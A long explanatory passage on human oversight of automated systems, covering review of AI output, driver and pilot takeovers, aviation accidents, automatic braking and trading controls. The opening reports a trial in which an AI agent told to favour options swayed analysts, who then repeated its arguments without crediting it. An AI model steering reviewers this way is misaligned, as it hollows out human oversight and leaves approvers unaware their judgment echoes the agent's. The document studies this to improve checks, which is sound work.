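Already having an opinion gave analysts only limited protection against the agent's influence. Analysts who had taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, 53 points more often than when it agreed. The agent stated its preference first in 77% of the decisions, and in 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Experience, education and trust in AI made no reliable difference, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026).

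The coin's direct effect on the final recommendation was only 17 points and not statistically significant. But in an exploratory analysis, the agent's four earlier leanings correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. A manager who checked only the recommendation would have seen it after the coin had already determined much of the outcome.

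The analysts' own accounts gave little sign of this. About half (52%) considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

The trial measured deference, and the 86% can't be used as a detection rate because neither option was wrong. The analysts were new to farming, and it may even be sensible to take honest advice from a competent assistant on an unfamiliar subject. But an organisation that counts the analyst's approval as a second opinion may only be getting the agent's opinion again. Many organisations could get the same opinion, because an agent with no assigned leaning chose the same five options in 91% of test runs.

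The result comes from one task with synthetic data and an agent instructed to take sides. Nearly a third of the analysts had at most two years' experience in analysis, and the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 analysts had started. The agent also helped the analysts avoid errors and work faster. Serious flaws in method or code affected 55% of the analyses done without AI, compared with 6% of those done with it, and the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65.

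### When a person improves on the machine

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The marketing site Martech Zone puts the difference at 0.23 standard deviations, but wrongly says the combination did worse than either alone. The combination usually beat people working alone, as *The Human-AI Collaboration Paradox* points out.

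The results behind this average varied by task. Combinations of people and AI tended to underperform on decisions and did better on creative work, according to MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024). They also did better where people alone were more accurate than the AI. Where the AI was more accurate, giving people the final say made the results worse. *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024) gives the example of spotting fake reviews, where the AI alone was right 73% of the time. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI has improved so much since then that it is probably now more accurate than people on more tasks.

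That doesn't settle whether ratification is worthwhile, because accuracy counts every error equally. Suppose the agent from the previous section, whose actions are wrong 1% of the time, is paired with the reviewer who stops 60% of wrong actions and 2% of correct ones. In every 1,000 actions, she lets through 4 of the 10 wrong ones and stops about 20 correct ones, so errors rise from 10 to about 24. The combination would look like a failure in an experiment that measured only accuracy, but the review gains $48 per action because a missed error costs fifty times as much as a false alarm.

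Medicine has some clear successes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups that combined people and AI systems were more accurate than either alone because the two made different errors, which partly cancelled out. Raghu and colleagues got a similar benefit with photographs of the retina by giving some images to the algorithm and others to doctors. An approver who has read the machine's answer first is less likely to make errors that differ from the machine's. In the Anthropic trial, most analysts ended up with the agent's view, so combining their answers with the agent's would have cancelled very few errors.

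### What might improve a check

The obvious remedy is for the reviewer to decide before she sees the machine's answer. Anthropic's researchers suggest that agents ask for the user's view first, or present the strongest case for each option. Their trial tested neither, but it suggests that having an opinion first offers limited protection, because the analysts gave up 60% of their existing opinions when the agent disagreed. Writing the judgment down first might make people hold to it more firmly, and would at least leave a record if they changed it. But the reviewer then has to do the whole job herself, and in the refund example, a six-minute check already used up everything it saved.

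Planted errors are harder to assess. Wolfe's group tried seven ways of getting people to miss fewer rare targets, including forcing them to slow down and having two people search together. The only one that worked was to insert short bursts in which targets were common and tell people whether they had answered correctly. People then found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting known cases among the real ones did no better than screening every image twice.

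Planting a few errors may not make errors common enough for the reviewer to catch more of them. If 2 of 1,000 requests are wrong and the operator plants 20 more, errors still make up only about 2% of what the reviewer sees. To reach the 50% at which Wolfe's searchers missed only 7%, the operator would have to plant almost 1,000 and double the reviewer's work. But the operator can also use planted errors to measure the reviewer's detection rate. If she catches 30 out of 50, her rate on errors of that kind is probably between about 45% and 75%. This estimate is rough, but much better than assuming 60%, provided the planted errors resemble the machine's real ones.

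Sending a reviewer only the riskiest actions makes errors more common among those she sees. Suppose 10 of 1,000 actions are wrong, and a filter sends her the riskiest 100, which include 8 of the 10. Errors now make up 8% of what she reviews rather than 1%. If she would have caught 7 of the 10 by reading everything, she has to catch 7 of the 8 to do as well, which is difficult. Slightly more errors may therefore get through with the filter, but she has 900 fewer actions to review and can spend the time saved on the other 100.

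An approval request can also cover a whole plan instead of a single step. In Claude Code's Plan Mode, the user reviews and edits the agent's plan before it does anything. Anthropic says users tend to want to exercise judgment at this level. Reviewing a plan early would also have suited the farming trial, where the important choices came before the recommendation. But it won't catch a step that departs from the plan, so the user may still need to intervene later.

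### Whether a weak check does harm

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms in government. He argues that people can't do what the policies expect of them, and that the requirement then makes matters worse by lending legitimacy to flawed systems. In an earlier article, quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (2021), he also objected to presenting human involvement, even "meaningful" involvement, as a cure for algorithmic harm.

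Whether requiring human approval helps depends largely on what the agency would have done without the requirement. Suppose a system would wrongly refuse 1,000 people a year and its reviewers catch 10% of those refusals. If the agency would have run the system anyway, the reviewers spare 100 people a year. If it adopted the system only because the reviewers made it look safe, the requirement has led to 900 wrong refusals a year. Green's argument is strongest in the second case, but it is often hard for outsiders to tell which case applies.

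One reply to Green is that a person's approval can be useful even if it catches few mistakes. The people who build and run a refund program might take more care if they know someone may look at its output. Approval also makes a named person answerable for each decision.

The Cigna case gives this reply only limited support. Deterrence needs a real chance of being caught, and the people who built PXDX knew that the doctors wouldn't open the files. Van Terheyden's letter carried a doctor's name, but she had refused about 60,000 claims in one month, and holding her responsible for refusing his would put too little blame on the people who designed the process. On the other hand, Cigna kept monthly scorecards of how many cases each doctor cleared and how fast. Reporters used those records to show how little checking took place, but only after someone had passed them on.

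## Can a person take over in time when automation hands back control?

In a handover, the car or aircraft keeps moving while the person works out what is going on, whereas the reviewers in the previous section judged one proposal at a time and nothing got worse while they thought.

### The hardest cases and the least practice

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) explains why handovers are likely to go badly. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave operators with an arbitrary collection of difficult ones. Operators also stop practising. An experienced plant operator can move a process to a new setting smoothly with a few actions, whereas a novice overshoots and corrects. After months of only watching, the experienced operator may control the plant like a novice. Operators have to take over when something is probably wrong, which is when they need more skill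 than usual.

An operator who takes over needs to know what the process is doing at that moment, as well as how to control it. People who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to act as soon as an alarm sounds can't do that, and the automation may have hidden the fault by compensating for it until it no longer could. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the most spending on operator training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

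Bainbridge argued from other people's research and ran no experiment. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different parts of the automation switched off. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours each, mostly in highly automated aircraft. Only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows which way to steer) turned off. The group's hand-flying was still mostly sound, so Bainbridge seems to have been too pessimistic about manual skills, at least those that people once learned thoroughly.

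The pilots had much more trouble with the thinking that hand-flying requires. Without the computer that normally follows the route, 7 of the 16 misplaced the point at which to abandon the approach by two nautical miles or more. Three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant navigation error.

The researchers also made every airspeed reading in the cockpit wrong and disabled the system that normally reports instrument failures. All 16 pilots said aloud that something was wrong, but 15 followed the false reading until the stall warning went off. (An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift.) Half the pilots got at most 2 stall warnings before they solved the problem, and the other half got between 4 and 13.

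Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the session had more stall warnings. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep these skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing. But the study had no comparison group of pilots who usually fly by hand, and people who daydream may simply be worse at diagnosing faults. The copilot in the simulator had been told not to point out problems, so a real crew would probably do better. More training may not easily fix the problem, since pilots who had practised with puzzling instrument readings at their airline did no better than the rest.

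### How long drivers take

Airline pilots train for failures, but most drivers never do. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton had 26 people use an automated car in a simulator while they either watched the system or read a newspaper. The car travelled at 70 mph in normal motorway traffic and prompted them every 30 to 45 seconds to take control or give it back. The fastest response took 1.9 seconds and the slowest 25.7, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). At 70 mph, a car travels about 60 metres in 1.9 seconds and 800 metres in 25.7 seconds. Responses were slower and more varied when people had been reading.

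Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for different experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, in which drivers had little reason to hurry. Comparisons within studies showed what made a difference:

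| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the deadline | 1.35 seconds longer |
| Holding a device such as a phone | 1.33 seconds longer |
| Second takeover rather than first | 1.00 second shorter |
| Audible alert rather than a purely visual one | 1.41 seconds shorter (few studies) |

Takeover time therefore depends partly on how much of a hurry people are in. The slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment might have been much quicker in an emergency. But in many experiments the same person takes over repeatedly, and that practice probably makes them faster than an owner whose car hands back control for the first time in months.

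Averages are also the wrong figure for judging safety. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that some drivers may have taken much longer than the averages in the pooled studies, and that collisions happen among these outliers. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) found the same long tail of slow responses in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles. Researchers commonly give distracted drivers seven seconds to take over. In one experiment in the review, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If their times followed a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail, about 8% of such drivers would need more than seven seconds and about 1% more than ten. The situation wasn't urgent, so these percentages may be too high for an emergency.

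Takeover times have been shorter in real cars. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, whose average times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. The drivers were probably testers who were supposed to be watching the road, so their times are of little use in predicting how quickly someone who is reading would take over.

### Hands on the wheel and a grasp of the situation

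Some researchers measure takeover time until the driver's hands are back on the wheel. Others, including Liang and colleagues, measure it until the first deliberate input, usually turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%. The time drivers take to put their hands on the wheel hardly varies between situations, perhaps because the movement is mostly a reflex. But drivers can also make a deliberate input, such as turning the wheel, without knowing what is in the next lane.

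Venturer's *Literature Review of Handover Issues*, written for a British driverless-car project, describes an experiment in which drivers responded to the handover signal immediately but then braked less effectively than people who had been driving all along. The review attributes the less effective braking to the drivers who took over being less aware of the situation.

*Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) measured how long the after-effects last, using data from 37 experienced drivers in a motion simulator, on a motorway with a 70 mph limit. In one drive the automation switched off every six minutes, and in another when the driver had looked away from the road for at least ten seconds. The drivers made few steering corrections in the first ten seconds after a handover, then a burst of them, and their steering settled only after about 35 to 40 seconds. A car at 70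 mph travels about 1.25 kilometres in 40 seconds.

Drivers also watched the road more steadily after the regular handovers than after those triggered by looking away, partly because the second kind happened only to people who weren't looking. But these handovers also seemed to teach some drivers to pay attention, since about half had learned to keep the automation on by the third handover.

Forty seconds is far longer than the warning recommended in most studies. Liang and colleagues propose that a car should predict how long its driver will need to take over and then add a buffer. In ten earlier experiments, the recommended warning was on average 6 seconds longer than the takeover time of 2.65 seconds. This difference is only a rough guide, because the researchers could recommend only the warning times they had tested. A driver who gets a very early warning and sees no problem ahead may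 also treat it as a false alarm.

### Air France 447

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, was carrying 228 people from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on the night of 31 May 2009. The times below are in UTC and come from the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French air accident investigators.

At about 2:02 the captain left the two copilots in the cockpit. At 2:10:05 the airspeed readings became wrong, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The automation detected that its speed measurements disagreed, disconnected the autopilot, and switched the flight controls to a mode with fewer protections against pilot error. The copilots now had to fly by hand with unreliable speeds on their displays. There was a procedure for this situation, but they didn't use it because they never recognised the situation.

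The pilots' control inputs destabilised the flight path, and they didn't notice that the aircraft was approaching a stall. The captain returned to the cockpit about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, when the aircraft was already stalling. Nobody diagnosed the stall, and at 2:14:28 the aircraft hit the sea, killing everyone on board.

The crew had 4 minutes and 23 seconds between the disconnection and the impact, about ten times as long as the slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment needed to take over. They had less time than that to save the aircraft, because recovering from a stall uses up altitude. Still, they had control from the start but didn't understand what was happening, so a few more seconds of warning would have helped only if the warning had contained more information.

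The accident resembles the false-airspeed test that Casner and colleagues later ran, but in the simulator 14 of the 16 pilots lowered the nose at the first stall warning, which is how recovery begins. They knew they were in an experiment, which probably made them more alert to trouble. The BEA made 41 safety recommendations, on subjects including training, cockpit design and the arrangements for relieving the captain, so it evidently didn't see the two copilots as the whole problem.

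### The Uber test car in Tempe

In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road at night. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes, with an Uber operator in the driver's seat to supervise it. The timeline combines *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the US; *Blind Spot*, an article published by the education company DeepLearning.AI; and a news brief by Smart Cities Dive.

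| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg but doesn't predict that she will cross its path | Looking down towards her phone, with no alert |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer around her, as if she were stationary | No alert |
| 1.2 | Identifies an imminent collision, with emergency braking disabled | No alert |
| About 1 | | Looks back at the road |
| 0.2 | Alerts the operator that it is slowing down | Has already looked up |
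| 0.02 | Travelling at 39 mph | Begins to steer left |

The software kept changing its classification of Herzberg, and each change reset its record of her movement. As a result, it gave the operator only a fifth of a second's notice, even though it had data on Herzberg for more than five seconds. The operator's job was more monitoring than handover, because Uber relied on her to notice the danger herself.

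The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause, and Uber's failure to guard against complacency among operators as a contributing one. Uber had also removed several backups. It had disabled its own software's emergency braking because it behaved erratically, and had deactivated the emergency braking that Volvo builds into the car. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the safety drivers in each car from two to one, as Fortune (2019) reported.

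By a rough estimate, an alarm when the car first detected Herzberg would have given a driver enough time to stop. The car was initially travelling at 45 mph, or about 20 metres a second, so it was roughly 110 metres away at that point. A driver with the average takeover time of 2.7 seconds would have started to brake with about 55 metres left, and hard braking from that speed on a dry road takes about 30 metres. But a car that sounded an alarm for every object it couldn't classify would sound it constantly, and drivers would soon ignore it.

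An alarm 1.2 seconds before impact would have been too late for most people. Automatic braking at that point probably couldn't have prevented the collision either, but it could have cut the impact speed to below 20 mph if the brakes had responded at once. Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

### When every car asks at once

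In Tempe, one operator supervised one car. Waymo's taxis have no driver, and one remote worker can help many cars because they seldom need help at the same time. In December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that the staff couldn't keep up, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

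A hypothetical example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a company has 500 cars, each of which asks for help once per hour of driving, and ten remote workers who take 30 seconds per request. The workers can answer 20 requests a minute and receive about eight, so they are idle more than half the time. If a power cut makes each car ask five times as often, or once every 12 minutes of driving, the workers can no longer keep up. At 20 answers a minute, each car gets one every 25 minutes on average. It drives for 12 of those minutes and waits for the other 13, so just over half the fleet is stopped at any given time.

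The workers in this example never tire, unlike the reviewer in Turan's simulation, and never make mistakes. The company's error was to staff for the average number of requests, as if each car ran into difficulty independently. A power cut, a storm or a faulty software update affects every car at once. Under Saketos and colleagues' rule for busy experts, a model asks less often as the queue grows. This would shorten the waits, but only by letting cars cross more junctions without confirmation, and the company would need to know beforehand that they can do so safely.

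### A safe state if nobody responds

Because some people will respond late or not at all, a system that hands back control needs a safe state it can reach without human help. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response whatever it cost. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the plant.

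UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, applies the same idea to cars. When the system can't continue, it must signal the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must begin a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which normally means slowing to a stop. The car must wait at least ten seconds after the signal before beginning this manoeuvre, unless there is a severe fault. The regulation also requires the car to brake by itself when a collision is imminent, which Uber's software could not do in Tempe.

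Ten seconds is enough for most drivers in the experiments, but the car starts to slow down while the slowest are still getting ready. This is much better than continuing without a driver, but a stationary car in a motorway lane may be hit from behind, and a few hundred stationary taxis can block a city's junctions. Designers therefore have to consider where the car will stop and how many others may stop at the same time.

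An aircraft can't stop in flight, so its fallback might be to hold a nose angle and engine power known to keep it flying steadily without a speed reading while the crew work out what is wrong.

The ten-second rule protects against a driver who doesn't respond. It gives much less protection when a driver grabs the wheel after nine seconds and cancels the manoeuvre before understanding the situation. On Merat and colleagues' figures, that driver's steering may take another half a minute to settle. Automatic emergency braking can cover part of that period if it stays on after the handover. Uber introduced a related change after the crash by making Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking available while its own software was driving.

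## When is it safer for the machine to act without waiting?

When an airliner loses an engine late in its take-off run, the pilots have one or two seconds to notice the warning, work out what it means and begin to stop. By comparison, drivers took an average of 2.7 seconds just to take over a car. Nobody can sensibly approve a machine's proposal in one or two seconds, so the designer has to choose between warning the pilots and letting the machine act.

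### An engine failure on the runway

Pilots use a decision speed, V1, which depends on the aircraft's weight, the length of the runway and other conditions. If an engine fails below V1, they should stop, because there is still enough runway. If it fails at V1 or above, they should take off on the remaining power and make an emergency landing.

Crews sometimes break this simple rule. Inagaki reports in a chapter of Scerbo and Mouloua's *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (1998) that crews reject about one take-off in 3,000, and that about one rejection in 1,000 ends with the aircraft overrunning the runway. In 58% of those overruns, the crew had rejected the take-off above V1. Crews could have avoided 80% of the overruns by continuing the take-off or by stopping correctly.

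Inagaki built a probability model of the decision. Its variables are the chance that the engine warning is false, the pilot's delay, the chance that the pilot misjudges the warning or can't decide whether it is true, and the loss from each wrong or late decision. An undecided pilot either trusts the warning and assumes the engine has failed, or distrusts it and assumes the engine works. Inagaki used the model to compare the expected loss from leaving the decision to each kind of pilot with that from leaving it to the machine.

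| When the warning sounds | Who can begin to stop by V1 | Who has the lower expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Far below V1 | Pilot and machine | The pilot |
| Nearer V1 | Pilot and machine | Depends on the circumstances |
| Almost at V1 | Only the machine | Depends on the circumstances |
| Later still | Neither | The machine |

In the last row, the machine is allowed only to continue the take-off. Inagaki ruled out letting it stop the aircraft because no pilot who was trying to fly would accept that.

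An example with invented numbers shows why the answer changes once it is too late to stop a takeoff. Suppose 80% of engine-failure warnings are true, an emergency landing after a real failure costs $100,000, and an overrun costs $20 million. A machine that always continues has an expected cost of 0.8 × $100,000, or $80,000. A pilot who tries to stop 2% of the time has an expected cost of 0.98 × $80,000 + 0.02 × $20 million, or $478,400. A better pilot could get closer to $80,000 but never below it. Continuing is right whether or not the engine has failed, so judging whether the warning is true no longer helps.

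Waiting for the pilot has some value early in the takeoff run. If stopping costs $20,000 and the machine stops at every warning, the expected cost per warning is $20,000. A pilot who recognises half of the false warnings avoids 10% of the stops, lowering the expected cost to $18,000. This assumes that the pilot can still stop in time after mistaking a real failure for a false warning.

The machine isn't always the better choice when it can act in time and a person can't. Just before a plane reaches V1 on takeoff, the machine can begin to stop in time and the pilot can't, but if the warning is false, the machine will brake hard from high speed for no reason. Parasuraman and Byrne's summary of the model, in a passage reproduced by Taylor & Francis, is therefore a little too simple in giving control to the automation when the person can't respond effectively in time.

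Better displays could help the pilot. An "engine failure" message means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so the pilot has to interpret it under pressure. In the model, a display that shows "go" instead makes the pilot as good as the machine once it is too late to stop. But Inagaki reports that in experiments with Takae and Moray, better displays alone didn't make decisions as accurate as shifting authority between pilot and machine did.

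Inagaki, Moray and Itoh also tested the idea on 30 students who ran a simulated heating plant with leaking and bursting pipes. The computer's warnings were right 100%, 90% or 70% of the time, depending on the group. Far more accidents happened when the computer could only warn and advise than when it could also send a repair crew or shut down the plant. The computer limited fluid loss from severe faults better than the students did, even when its warnings were unreliable. The students did better on small faults when the warnings were reliable. Inagaki concluded from the pattern of needless shutdowns that people should keep control when the aim is to avoid them.

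The experiment suggested an arrangement that Inagaki calls level 6.5, which is missing from Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The computer announces what it is about to do and then does it, without giving the operator a chance to veto it. The announcement is only meant to avoid surprising the operator.

### Warning a driver or braking for them

Japan's Institute for Traffic Accident Research and Data Analysis examined 359 head-on and rear-end collisions from 1993 to 2001 and found that 38% of the drivers had neither braked nor steered away before the crash.

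In *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) compared a car that warns a driver who isn't braking for a danger with one that brakes automatically. A warning prevents the crash only if the computer detects the danger, the computer detects that the driver isn't braking, and the driver responds in time. Its chance of success is the product of those three probabilities. Automatic braking requires only the first two steps. If the computer detects 95% of dangers and 99% of inactive drivers, and 60% of warned drivers respond in time, a warning prevents 56% of the crashes and automatic braking prevents 94%.

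False activations are equally likely with automatic braking and with warnings, but they do more harm when the car brakes, because the car behind may hit it. The computer can reduce them by waiting for more information. This works much better for automatic braking than for warnings, because any delay leaves a warned driver less time to react. Automatic braking can therefore require stronger evidence of danger than a warning can.

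Cars that brake automatically also have fewer rear-end crashes than cars that only warn the driver. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS) combines carmakers' data on vehicle equipment with police crash reports. Its 2022 study, as reported by Autoblog (2022), found that cars with only a forward-collision warning had 16% fewer rear-end crashes than cars with neither system, while cars with both the warning and automatic braking had 49% fewer. For crashes with injuries, the reductions were 19% and 53%. A later PARTS study of 98 million vehicles found reductions of 13% and 49%, according to the motoring site CarExplore. A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that pickup trucks with automatic braking had a 43% lower rate of rear-end crashes, according to F&I Magazine.

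PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) found that automatic action worked better than a warning alone, but the size of the benefit varied a great deal with the task. Automatic braking reduced rear-end crashes by 49.1%, but crashes with pedestrians and cyclists by only 8.5%. A lane-departure warning alone didn't significantly reduce the number of cars running off the road, while adding automatic steering correction reduced it by about 5%.

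The figures compare cars built with a system and cars built without one, and PARTS couldn't tell whether drivers had switched the system off. Cars with only a warning are probably older on average, since few newer models have a warning without automatic braking. PARTS dropped the comparison from its November 2025 study for that reason. Still, the gap between 16% and 49% is too large for the cars' age alone to explain.

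A government task force rejected the argument that drivers would rely on automatic braking and stop watching the road. It reasoned that drivers hardly ever see emergency braking work and gain almost nothing by relying on a system that acts for only a few seconds before a crash. Japanese regulators had earlier taken the concern seriously enough that carmakers there introduced automatic braking only to make collisions less severe.

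Warnings can create reliance too. *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety* (Inagaki, 2005) describes an experiment in which 20 students drove with a cruise control that could brake only gently. When the car in front braked hard, an alert told them to take over. After seven trials with correct alerts, the alert failed to sound, and the students responded significantly later because they had started to wait for it instead of watching the car ahead.

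Drivers are more willing to let a car act for them than to let it block something they are doing. In simulator experiments that Inagaki and Sheridan describe, drivers readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake. They were reluctant to accept a system that stopped them from changing lanes into the path of a faster car, although it prevented more accidents than a warning did. A compromise is to stiffen the steering wheel so that the driver can still force the lane change. This gives up some safety, because a driver who hasn't seen the other car may turn the wheel harder, but it lets the driver complete a safe lane change that the computer has wrongly classified as dangerous.

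### Aircraft that take control from the pilot

Professional pilots also respond late to warnings. An analysis reported in Boeing's *Airliner* magazine in 1997 attributed 38% of airliner crashes into terrain over ten years to a late warning or an improper response by the pilots.

In 1995, for example, a Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia, even though the pilots responded to a ground warning at once. They applied full thrust to climb but forgot that they had earlier extended the speed brakes, which slow an aircraft down. Inagaki argues that retracting the brakes automatically could have prevented the crash. There seems to be little reason to want full thrust and speed brakes together, so automatic retraction would only have helped the pilots do what they were already trying to do.

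The automatic ground-collision avoidance system on the F-16 fighter compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. As Inagaki describes the design, the system first warns the pilot to pull up, and does nothing more if the pilot pulls up hard. If the pilot doesn't respond, it takes control, flies clear of the ground and then hands control back.

Fighter pilots often fly low and dive steeply on purpose, and they would soon switch off a system that interfered with this. The designers therefore required that the ground-avoidance system not impede the pilot. It waits until almost the last moment when it can still avoid the ground, by which point hardly any pilot would still be diving on purpose. The US Air Force, which began to install the system in 2014, credits it with saving several pilots, including a student who had passed out in a hard turn and couldn't have responded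 to any warning.

Loss of cabin pressure creates a similar problem more slowly. Pilots short of oxygen may become too confused to realise that they need help, so their silence doesn't mean that all is well. For its A350 airliner, Airbus considered a system with a veto window. It would warn the crew of unsafe cabin pressure and give them a chance to cancel the warning or take control. If they did neither, the aircraft would take the safer course by moving to one side of its airway, to avoid other traffic, and descending rapidly.

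In December 2025, Garmin's Autoland, which can land a small aircraft without a pilot's help, made its first landing in a real emergency, after a cabin lost pressure. The Royal Australian Air Force uses the case to teach the importance of fallback options and clear authority. One success is little evidence of how often such a system would fail. But the alternative is a pilot who may be unfit to fly, so even a fairly unreliable automatic landing could be an improvement.

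### Who has the last word

On 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo jet collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft had the collision-avoidance system TCAS, which coordinates its instructions so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends. The cargo crew followed its instruction to descend. The airliner's crew received an instruction to climb, but they descended because an air traffic controller had told them to.

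Following either TCAS or the controller would probably have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had followed the same one. Under TCAS, one aircraft would have climbed and the other descended. Under the controller's instruction alone, the airliner would have passed below the cargo jet, which would have stayed level. The collision happened because one crew followed TCAS while the other followed the controller, and the rules at the time were unclear about which took priority. International rules now require pilots to follow TCAS even if a controller instructs otherwise.

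Letting a pilot overrule a machine usually protects against the machine's mistakes. With TCAS it also creates a danger, because the instruction to each aircraft is based on the other aircraft complying with its own. A pilot who disregards an instruction for a sensible reason can still cause a collision.

Airbus later introduced a mode in which the autopilot, if it is on, flies the TCAS manoeuvre itself unless the pilots disconnect it and fly by hand. Previously, the aircraft followed the instruction only if a pilot acted. The change removes the pilot's reaction time and protects against a crew that freezes. A crew determined to obey the controller could still override the autopilot, so the rule that TCAS takes precedence over the controller is still necessary.

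An override must also work the way a frightened pilot will try to use it. In 1994, an Airbus A300 was approaching Nagoya, Japan, when the first officer accidentally selected the mode for abandoning a landing. The autopilot commanded a climb while the pilot pushed the nose down to land. The pilot didn't follow the procedure for cancelling the mode. Inagaki explains that the autopilot treated the pilot's push as a disturbance and countered it with a stronger command to climb. This conflict continued until the aircraft crashed.

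US rules in force since 2006 require that an automatic flight system not create a potential hazard when pilots try to override it (Flight Safety Foundation, 2006). Pushing or pulling harder on the controls, a pilot's first instinct, should therefore be safe even if it isn't the official way to switch the system off.

### What the Boeing 737 MAX lacked

The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. Boeing added MCAS because the larger engines changed how the aircraft handled close to a stall. Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and on another in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

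MCAS took its reading from only one of the aircraft's two angle sensors, so one fault was enough to activate it. Comparing the two would have shown that they disagreed, though not which was right. MCAS could then have stayed off, because the aircraft was flying normally. A system that has to act even when its sensors disagree would need a third reading or some other evidence.

Each MCAS command was limited in size, but MCAS could repeat it. When the pilots used their switches to bring the nose back up, MCAS waited a few seconds and pushed it down again, so the total movement was much larger than that of a single command. Emergency braking and the F-16's escape manoeuvre, in contrast, end when the danger has passed. A machine that acts without consent needs a limit on its total effect, and a person's attempt to reverse the action should count as a reason to stop.

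Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so the Indonesian crew had no way of knowing what was pushing the nose down. After the first crash, Boeing and the US aviation regulator told pilots how to cut power to the motor that MCAS used, but this wasn't enough to prevent the second. The Ethiopian crew cut the power, but at their high speed they couldn't move the controls back by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

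Boeing had tested how pilots would handle an unwanted MCAS command, but the NTSB found that the tests left out the other alarms that a failed angle sensor sets off at the same time. The pilots on the two flights faced several confusing problems instead of the one clear problem in the tests. Boeing's revised MCAS compares both sensors, acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and never pushes harder than the pilots can counter by pulling back.

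How rare false activations have to be depends on how much harm they do. If automatic braking prevents a crash that would have cost $20,000, and a needless stop costs $200 on average, the car can brake needlessly up to 100 times for each crash it prevents before it does more harm than good. An exchange that halts trading by mistake may also lose fairly little. A false MCAS activation could destroy the aircraft, which is as bad as the stall it was meant to help prevent. MCAS therefore had to prevent more crashes than it caused. Airliners stall so rarely that even a very low rate of false activations could be too high.

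## What have trading failures shown about limits and automatic halts?

On 1 August 2012, a faulty program at the US broker Knight Capital made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. Even at the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors spent on a claim, approving each trade would have required almost 1,800 people working at once. Prices would also have moved while the orders waited, so a sensible order could have become a bad one before anyone approved it.

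People in trading therefore approve something larger than an order. A trader decides to sell a certain amount of shares, and software splits the job into many small orders and chooses when to send them. Other controls have to catch whatever goes wrong after that:

- A pre-trade hard limit rejects an order before it reaches the exchange, for example because it is too large.
- A kill switch cancels a trading program's open orders and disconnects it from the market.
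- A price band prevents trades in a stock too far from its recent price.
- A market-wide halt is a circuit breaker that stops trading in all shares when the market has fallen by a set amount.

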